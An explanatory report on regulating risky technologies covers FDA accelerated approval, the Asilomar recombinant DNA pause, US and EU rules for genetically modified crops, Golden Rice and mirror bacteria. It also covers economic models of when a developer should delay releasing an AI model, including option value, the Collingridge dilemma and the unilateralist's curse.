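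In supplements' defense, adults can buy tens of thousands of products cheaply and without a prescription, and most are probably harmless. Geller and colleagues (2015) estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency rooms, while medicines send more than a million. But medicines are stronger, and the people taking them are often already sick. The FDA also knows medicines' benefits and can weigh them against the harm.

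We often don't know whether a supplement works, because companies can sell it without proof and so have no reason to pay for trials. Ginkgo was a bestselling memory aid for years before researchers tested whether it prevented dementia. The American government paid for the trial, which followed about 3,000 elderly people for around six years. The results, published in 2008, showed that it did not.

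### Faster routes

By 2025, most new drugs no longer took the full-length route. AIDS activists in the late 1980s argued that dying people could not wait for trials to measure survival, and the FDA responded in 1992 with accelerated approval. This lets a company win approval by showing an earlier effect, such as a tumour shrinking, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit with a further trial. Other programmes offer quicker reviews or more advice. Hwang reports that 33 of the 46 new drugs approved in 2025 used at least one of these programmes.

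The risk of accelerated approval is that the confirming trial fails or is never completed. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the company resisted withdrawing it, and it stayed on sale until April 2023. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that the FDA can require the confirming trial to be under way before approval and can withdraw a failed drug more quickly.

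The Trump administration's FDA went further in June 2025, announcing a voucher that cuts its target for a review from at least six months to one or two. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists nine approvals by July 2026 and states that the standards for safety and effectiveness have not changed. A company can qualify by offering an important new treatment, but also by lowering prices or moving production to the United States. According to BioSpace, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who heads a consumer group, objected that such goals fall outside the agency's job and that political appointees had too large a role in the decisions. The FDA has rejected at least one drug with a voucher. The deadline studies give some reason for concern about a two-month target, especially if reviewers feel they can't ask for more time.

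The FDA is also changing how much evidence it requires. Since the 1960s it had generally expected two successful trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in an article (summarised by BioPharma Dive) that one would normally be enough, ending what they called the "two-trial dogma". The FDA published a draft of the detailed policy in June. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the single trial must be particularly persuasive, and companies also need supporting evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of similar drugs. In the draft, the FDA also warns that the usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too lenient when a drug looked unlikely to work beforehand, which is the problem in the invented example above.

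This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus supporting evidence in 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies behind a new drug since 2017. The draft changes the default, so that the FDA may have to explain why it wants a second trial, whereas companies used to have to explain why one was enough.

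Policies like these rely on experienced reviewers to spot weak applications, and the FDA has lost many of those reviewers. After a mass departure of staff in 2025, it still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its policies have also been unsettled. Makary resigned in May, and in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that some policies Makary had announced in journal articles were not official (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Diamantas was due to leave on 4 December. His replacement, Sara Brenner, is also acting, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before the president's term ends (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

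## Containment and case-by-case review in biotechnology

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but its maker may still study it in the laboratory. In the 1970s a group of biologists decided that some of their own experiments were too risky to do even in the laboratory. They asked colleagues around the world to stop these experiments, then worked out which laboratories were safe enough to resume them.

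### The pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a gene from one organism to DNA that a bacterium would copy, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus linked to tumours, into *E. coli*. The course's organiser, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

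By 1974 several other groups were planning to use bacteria to copy DNA from viruses and animals. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

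The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". That is probably true of scientists who published their work, but in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that later made dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The pause depended on scientists' standing among their colleagues, so it could not restrain people who never meant to publish.

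### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Containment would be strictest at first and would change as knowledge improved. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, would still have to wait.

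The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. The first, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some tasks. In P3, air flowed into the whole laboratory, and in P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

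Biological containment meant using microbes that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could alter *E. coli*, for example, so that it died in sunlight and needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. This was perhaps Asilomar's best idea, because a weakened microbe stays weak even when laboratory staff make mistakes. The guidelines then set the containment level for each type of experiment. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, which few scientists had access to.

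The fears soon looked exaggerated. In June 1977 a workshop of experts agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, later conceded that the people who wrote the rules should have consulted specialists in infection much earlier. Even so, the looser rules took effect only in January 1979, after thirty months in which the rules had hardly changed while the science advanced. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson blames part of the delay on the NIH, which had promised frequent revisions but had not set a procedure for making them.

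Under a procedure added in the 1978 revision, anyone could propose a change to the guidelines, the public could comment, and an advisory committee voted. From then on the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, exempting more experiments and lowering the containment required for others. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). The precautions may have prevented some accidents, but the safety record stayed clean as the NIH relaxed them, which is good evidence that the original risk estimates were too high.

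### Laboratories outside the rules

The guidelines were not law, but they worked because there were few early laboratories, their leaders knew one another, and most of them needed public money. An institution that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. The other federal agencies that funded such research soon adopted the same guidelines.

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the NIH's rules. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but scientists lobbied hard against legislation and no bill reached a floor vote in either chamber. The NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Several also asked the NIH to approve large-scale production of insulin and other proteins. Companies had reason to cooperate, since an accident, or even a reputation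 for secrecy, might have revived the bills.

Some towns acted without waiting for Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules with a few additions. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) treats this episode as a lasting change because it made governing recombinant DNA hazards a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy.

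A common criticism of Asilomar is that scientists kept the discussion to themselves. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, naming two signatories of the letter as inventors. An anniversary essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this style of self-government wins public acquiescence at first but breeds distrust later. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in under four days. But the seven laypeople on the Cambridge board, who had time to listen, reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, so including outsiders at Asilomar would not necessarily have prevented a similar result.

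Commercial pressure soon tested the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that he had mistaken it for an approved one, but the team kept working with the bacteria for weeks after discovering the breach before destroying them. Partners of Genentech, a new company, built an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying the natural human gene, a method the strictest rules did not cover. Those rules existed because natural DNA might carry unknown viral sequences. A synthetic gene contained none, so in this case the way around the rules was also safer. Genentech had bacteria making human insulin in 1978.

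### Two ways to approve a crop

Airtight cabinets cannot contain a crop that farmers have to grow outdoors. The 1976 guidelines barred the deliberate release of modified organisms. When universities and companies wanted field trials in the 1980s, governments had to decide which plants to allow outdoors, and the United States and Europe adopted different criteria.

The White House's 1986 *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* rested on the view that genetic engineering is not dangerous in itself, so agencies should judge the product rather than the method and could do so under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture asks whether a plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews plants that make their own insecticide, and the FDA covers food. Since 1992, consulting the FDA about new crops has been voluntary, though nearly all companies do it.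 The agencies have not always followed the framework's principle. For many years the Department of Agriculture reviewed a plant mainly if its developer had used DNA from a plant pest, which is a test of the method.

Since 1990, European law has regulated plants according to the method used to make them. A developer needs authorisation before growing or selling a genetically engineered plant, however small the change. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority assess the evidence and national governments then vote, but they usually fail to reach the majority needed to accept or reject the application, so the European Commission has to decide. BASF waited more than thirteen years for permission to grow a potato that made industrial starch. It received permission in 2010, gave up on the European market two years later, and then lost the authorisation in court.

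The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that Europe had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

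The two systems produced very different farms. More than 90 percent of American maize, soya and cotton is now genetically modified. EU farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Diets differ less, because the EU allows imports of dozens of modified crops for food and animal feed, and European livestock eat a lot of imported soya.

This contrast gave researchers something close to a natural experiment on health. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reviewed more than 900 publications. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten much less. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease and food allergies did not rise in North America relative to Europe after the food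 was introduced, as they should have if it caused these conditions on a large scale. National averages could hide a small effect, or one that takes decades to appear, and nobody recorded who had eaten what. Still, together with animal feeding studies and chemical analyses, the comparison makes a large effect on health very unlikely.

Klümper and Qaim (2014) pooled 147 studies of genetically modified crops and found average yields 22 percent higher and pesticide use 37 percent lower, with larger gains in poorer countries. But the National Academies found no sign that the crops had sped up the long-run growth of American yields. These findings are compatible because insect-resistant plants help most where farmers could not control insects before, and American farmers already had good pesticides. European farmers therefore lost some benefit through Europe's caution, but less than the pooled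 average suggests.

The harm that did appear came from how farmers used the crops. Millions of them sprayed the same weedkiller, glyphosate, on crops bred to tolerate it, and resistant weeds spread. Reviewing one plant at a time is poorly suited to catching this, because no single variety causes the problem. The EPA did better with insect-resistant crops by requiring farmers to plant part of their land with ordinary varieties, so that some insects without resistance would survive and breed. The National Academies found that this requirement had delayed resistance, and that resistance came sooner where farmers neglected the requirement.

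### StarLink and the limits of a partial approval

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, for animal feed and industrial use only. Its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, as some known allergens do, so the agency did not allow the maize in human food. The company that developed it, which became part of Aventis, was supposed to make sure growers kept it separate from the food supply.

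American grain passes through shared harvesters, trucks and silos, and maize pollen blows into neighbouring fields. In September 2000, tests commissioned by a coalition of campaign groups found DNA from StarLink maize in taco shells. Companies recalled nearly 300 products. StarLink was grown on less than one percent of the country's maize land, but Carter and Smith (2007) estimated that it lowered maize prices by about 7 percent for at least a year. Farmers who had never planted it bore much of that loss, although they later won a settlement of about $110 million.

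Nobody proved that StarLink made anyone ill. Government scientists tested the blood of 28 people who had reported possible allergic reactions and found no antibodies to the protein. The EPA's expert advisers thought this made an allergy less likely but did not rule it out. The agency had sensibly withheld approval for food, but it had relied on the grain trade to keep feed corn separate from food corn, which the trade could not do. In 2001 the EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone.

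The recall mostly worked, but it took years. Aventis gave up its registration and the government bought contaminated seed, so traces in the harvest dwindled, though officials advised mills to test for StarLink until 2008. It helped that domesticated maize can't spread without farmers, because its kernels stay attached to the cob, and that most American growers buy new seed every year. A plant that reproduced well in the wild would have been much harder to remove.

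### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Golden Rice is the best-known case against this kind of caution. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000 that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year from vitamin A deficiency, and that about half of them die within a year. No country let farmers grow the rice commercially until 2021.

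In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India alone. People often mistake this for a count of lives. If a child's death counts as 60 lost years, the figure corresponds to about 23,000 deaths, or fewer if part of the total comes from blindness.

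Even that assumes a useful version of Golden Rice existed from the early 2000s. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a version with up to 23 times as much arrived only in 2005. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover (2017) argued that breeding problems held Golden Rice back more than activists or regulators did. In field trials, the line that breeders first chose yielded less than ordinary rice, and Indian researchers reported in 2017 that the inserted DNA had damaged a gene involved in growth. Meanwhile, vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice, although it later rose somewhat.

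Supporters reply that regulation slowed the breeding. Approval applies to one particular insertion of DNA, so researchers had to commit to a line early and repeat much of the work when it failed. Field trials needed permits, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. These are fair points, but they make it impossible to say how many of the lost years came from the rules. The delay in Bangladesh is easier to attribute to regulation, because researchers there applied for approval in November 2017 with a finished variety and still had no decision more than six years later.

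The Philippines moved faster, approving Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for commercial growing in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permits, along with those for an insect-resistant aubergine, after farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued. The court relied on the precautionary principle and cited scientific uncertainty about safety. Food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had all found the rice safe to eat. No new food could meet a demand for full certainty, and the court did not give comparable weight to the children who might go without vitamin A. This is the bias Sunstein described, in which people consider the risks of acting but ignore those of waiting.

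### Europe changes its test

Newer methods have made it harder to defend regulating organisms by the technique used to make them. Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA in ways that ordinary breeding might also have done. In 2018 the EU's highest court nevertheless ruled that such plants fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms.

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that replaces this approach for many plants. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that EU lawmakers now want to judge plants more by their final genetic make-up than by how breeders made them. That brings Europe closer to the principle the United States adopted in 1986. The regulation covers plants made by targeted changes to their own genes or by adding genes from plants that could breed with them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained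 by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories of these plants.

Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the plants are exempt from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms, though seed bags must carry a label and emergency powers still apply if a plant proves dangerous. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and national governments may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide can't enter category 1, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same trait. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, so the rules for organic farming still depend on how a plant was made.

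Critics think Parliament gave away too much, and a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) on the day of the vote accuses it of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. Much of the worry is about patents, since a company could own a trait that looks like the product of ordinary breeding. The regulation requires category 1 applicants to disclose relevant patents but leaves fair licensing to a voluntary code. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that Europe still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. The new rules apply only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that edited plants stay under the old ones until then.

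### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, fifty years after Berg's letter, 38 scientists warned their colleagues against creating mirror organisms, which do not yet exist (CNRS Le Journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*).

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and the enzymes that break down proteins work on only one form, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria probably could not attack it either. If it found enough food and spread through soil and water, nobody would have a way to remove it.

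The main uncertainty is whether a mirror organism could find enough food. It might starve, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. But some, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and a builder could engineer the bacterium to use ordinary sugars. The scientists who gave the warning also doubted that the Asilomar remedy of using a weakened strain would be enough, because safeguards can fail and someone else could leave them out.

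Mirror life fits Gardiner's conditions for a worst-case rule better than modified crops did. Nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome would be intolerable, and the biology makes it at least plausible. Giving up mirror cells would also sacrifice little. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell. Some of those who signed the warning had wanted to build one, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the project. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, called creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

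Scientists also have more time to act on mirror life than Berg's group had. Berg's group wrote when several laboratories were already planning the experiments, whereas Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, put the first mirror organism ten to thirty years away. Funders could refuse to pay for one long before anyone could build it. As in 1976, refusing funds would not stop a private company or a secret state programme. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research.

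Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about where research toward one should stop, including whether to build a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. The ribosome would let chemists make large mirror proteins much more cheaply, but it would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror bacterium to make.

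## When it pays to wait before a release

The pause that Berg's group requested in 1974 delayed some useful experiments so that biologists could learn about the risks. A company with a new AI model faces a similar choice between releasing it now and testing it for longer. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile, and a small example with invented numbers shows most of the factors that matter.

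### An example with two periods

Suppose a model will be useful for two years. If it is sound, it brings society a benefit of 10 per year. If it is harmful, it causes a net loss of 60 per year. The probability that it is harmful is 0.1, and the developer can't tell at the start whether it is.

Releasing the model now is worth, on average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 in the first period. If the developer can withdraw a model that has turned out to be harmful, only sound models stay in use and the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 12. If nobody can withdraw it, the second period is worth another 3, for a total of 6.

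The developer could instead spend one period testing the model before release. A perfect test lets only sound models through, so waiting is worth nothing in the first period and 9 in the second. If the test misses half of harmful models, the developer releases a harmful one with probability 0.05, and the second-period value drops to 9 − 0.05 × 60 = 6. If the test gives no information, the developer has lost a period and the second-period value is 3.

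| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with recall after one period | 12 |
| Wait one period for a perfect test | 9 |
| Release now, without recall | 6 |
| Wait for a test that misses half of harmful models, without recall | 6 |
| Wait for a test that shows nothing, without recall | 3 |

The model's benefits and dangers are the same in every row, so the best choice depends on whether the release can be reversed and how good the test is. If recall works, the developer should release now. If recall is impossible, waiting is better only if the test catches more than half of harmful models.

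The same pattern holds if a recall prevents only part of the damage. Let *r* be the share of second-period damage it prevents and *t* the share of harmful models that the test catches. Releasing now is worth 6 + 6*r* and waiting is worth 3 + 6*t*, so waiting is better only if *t* exceeds *r* by more than one half.

These cut-offs depend on the numbers chosen. Recall does not undo the harm done in the first period, so if a harmful model did more than 90 in harm per period, waiting for a perfect test would be better than releasing at once, even with perfect recall. False alarms make waiting less valuable. Waiting for a test that catches every harmful model but rejects a third of the sound ones is worth only 6, which is no better than releasing at once without recall.

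### The value of an open option

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works out the general argument for waiting, using the choice between developing a natural area now and preserving it for the time being. Development is permanent, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If better information will arrive in the meantime, preservation has extra value because the owner can still act on what people learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, and a comparison based only on today's best estimates will miss it.

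In the example, waiting is worth 3 if the developer learns nothing and 9 if the test is perfect, so the quasi-option value is 6. An irrevocable release beats waiting by 3 if this value is left out, but waiting wins by 3 once it is included. The OECD points out that the argument needs all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Delaying even a frightening product therefore has no option value if nobody learns anything from the delay.

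*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defends the concept against a critic who thought the value could be negative. It shows that information that arrives independently of development always strengthens the case for waiting, but that development can still be the better choice. Arrow and Fisher had already written that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

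It doesn't necessarily follow that the less we know, the more careful we should be. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined whether people should consume less of a possibly toxic product today if scientists will know more about the danger tomorrow. They considered a product whose damage grows with total consumption, as it does for greenhouse gases.

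The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. They will be able to adjust their later consumption to what they learn, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But the news might be very bad, and people who want to be ready for that will cut back early. Gollier and colleagues found that, for the main kinds of risk they studied, the second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how much more people save when their future becomes less certain.

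For one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only for people who would accept a coin toss between doubling and halving everything they consume. Most people would probably refuse, so the condition is hard to meet. Oddly, it supports early caution for people who are relatively relaxed about risk.

Irreversible damage strengthens the case for caution. In a numerical example with people who are exactly indifferent to the coin toss, better information alone did not change early consumption, but it reduced consumption when people could not undo the damage. For more risk-averse people, the effects worked in opposite directions, so early consumption could rise or fall. Gollier and Treich later wrote that advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects.

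The case for delaying a release is therefore stronger when the release would rule out a choice that someone will soon be able to make with better information. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to delay. Publishing a model's weights is a single step that nobody can undo, so it resembles developing the land in Arrow and Fisher's example more than consuming a little of a toxic product.

### Why recall gets harder with time

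A release that is easy to reverse at first may become hard to reverse later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that early on, when society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so, and by the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The UCLA Law Review's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who benefit from it then resist change.

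In the example, *r* therefore falls over time. Suppose half of the damage continues after a recall because hospitals and banks have built the model into their systems and need a year to replace it. The value of releasing now then drops from 12 to 9, which is also the value of waiting for a perfect test. Facebook created a delay like this in 2014 when it gave existing apps a year to adjust to its new rules, which let Kogan's quiz keep its access.

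The Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as roughly the same as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. But faster lawmaking would solve only part of the dilemma, since a legislature that acts early still doesn't know what to prohibit.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable. According to Genus and Stirling, these included keeping several technologies available so that society does not rely on one, and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. If a hospital can switch AI suppliers within a day, for example, withdrawing any one supplier's system is much less disruptive.

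### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. People may discover seriously harmful uses for the new technology (a "disaster"), and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

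Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and to add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

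In their example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, their formula implies that adoption should start after about 18 years and finish after a little over 40. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should start after about nine years but take almost 60 to finish.

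A technology that promises faster growth should take longer to spread, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of its benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption, though still in steps.

Private companies adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that harms society can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the damage its companies don't bear. If governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

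The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, which is a weak basis for a 40-year schedule. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, some early adoption becomes more attractive, a case Acemoglu and Lensman leave for later work. Faster adoption may also be best if governments can prevent the harmful uses directly.

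### Approval, withdrawal or liability

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning happens with time. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), a company pays for tests before release, and everyone continues to learn from the product afterwards. The product is either good or bad for society, and each piece of evidence raises or lowers confidence that it is good.

The best policy for society has three cut-offs for confidence that the product is good. The company should abandon the product if confidence falls to the lowest cut-off and release it if confidence reaches the highest. After release, it should withdraw the product if confidence falls to the middle one. Without rules, the company would skip the tests, release immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one.

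Liability works perfectly if the company collects all the benefits of a good product and pays for all the harm of a bad one. But some products, such as vaccines, also benefit people who never buy them. A fully liable company bears all the losses from such a product but receives only some of the gains, so it tests too little and withdraws the product too early.

A company loses less when a regulator orders it to withdraw a product than when it has to pay damages, so the threat of withdrawal discourages development less. That threat can also lead the company to test for longer before release if tests are cheap, because a product with strong evidence behind it is likely to stay on the market longer.

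With approval regulation, the regulator decides when a product may go on sale and when it must come off, but the company decides whether to keep testing. If the company captures most of the benefits, it will persist with doubtful products, because it gains from success but does not pay for the harm of failure. Adding liability corrects this. If most of the benefits go to other people, the company gives up too soon, and the regulator should remove liability and set easier standards for both approval and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues say this reasoning would have justified early approval and legal protection for Covid-19 vaccines, which many governments offered.

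They see a similar pattern across industries. The safety of ordinary products depends mainly on liability. Aircraft face fairly lenient certification and substantial liability, while drugs face strict trials and few successful claims. The pattern is only approximate. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug does not prevent patients from suing, a year after it had largely protected the makers of approved medical devices from such suits.

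Henry and colleagues' analysis assumes that test results are public, that the company can pay whatever it owes and that withdrawal ends the harm. The second assumption fails for an AI-assisted epidemic, as Shavell's reasoning about companies' limited wealth implies. The third fails for open weights, which cannot be withdrawn, and this is a reason to require more evidence before release. But developers who give their weights away also capture little of the benefit, which in this analysis would be a reason for leniency. The results do not show which reason should take priority.

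### When any one of ten developers can release

In the examples so far, a single developer or regulator makes the decision. If several developers can each make a release that affects everyone, mistakes become more likely even if all of them are careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

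Suppose ten developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer wrongly judges the release safe with probability 0.05, independently of the others. All ten judge correctly with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the probability that at least one publishes is about 0.40. This can happen without any developer being greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

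Small disagreements about risk are enough to make one developer wait and another publish. In the two-period example without recall, waiting for a perfect test is better only if the chance of harm is above one in 13, or about 8 percent. A developer who estimates it at 10 percent should wait and one who estimates it at 5 percent should publish now, but nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to tell 5 percent from 10.

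Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought rabbits and had not, but one person doing so was enough. The problem is milder when people can reverse the action, though undoing it still wastes effort.

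The 0.40 figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. Developers who run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always erred together, the probability would be only 0.05. Real cases probably fall in between. Commercial pressure raises the probability. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but a company that expects to profit from a release has a further reason to think it safe.

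One remedy is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts. Another is for each to demand stronger evidence than it would alone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of four should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A majority vote would help even more, because in the example with ten developers, the chance that six or more err at once is about three in a million.

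Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, since one mistaken objection would block a useful release. If each of the ten has a 0.05 probability of wrongly judging a safe release dangerous, at least one will object 40 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often been right. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following the majority would have improved history. This is a good argument against applying the unilateralist's curse to every decision. It is weaker for releases that nobody can undo, such as the release of rabbits in Australia, because hospitals could have dropped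 handwashing if Semmelweis had been wrong.

### What waiting costs

Delay also does harm, which is why Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. In the two-period example, a rule against releasing anything that might be harmful is worth 0, less than every choice in the table. Modest changes in the benefits can also change which choice is best. If a sound model brought 14 per period instead of 10, releasing at once without recall would be worth 13.2, compared with 12.6 for waiting for a perfect test.

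*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar case about AI. It argues that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so either delaying or releasing it could lead to a catastrophe. A worst-case rule is therefore harder to apply to AI than to mirror bacteria, where giving up the technology would mean losing little.

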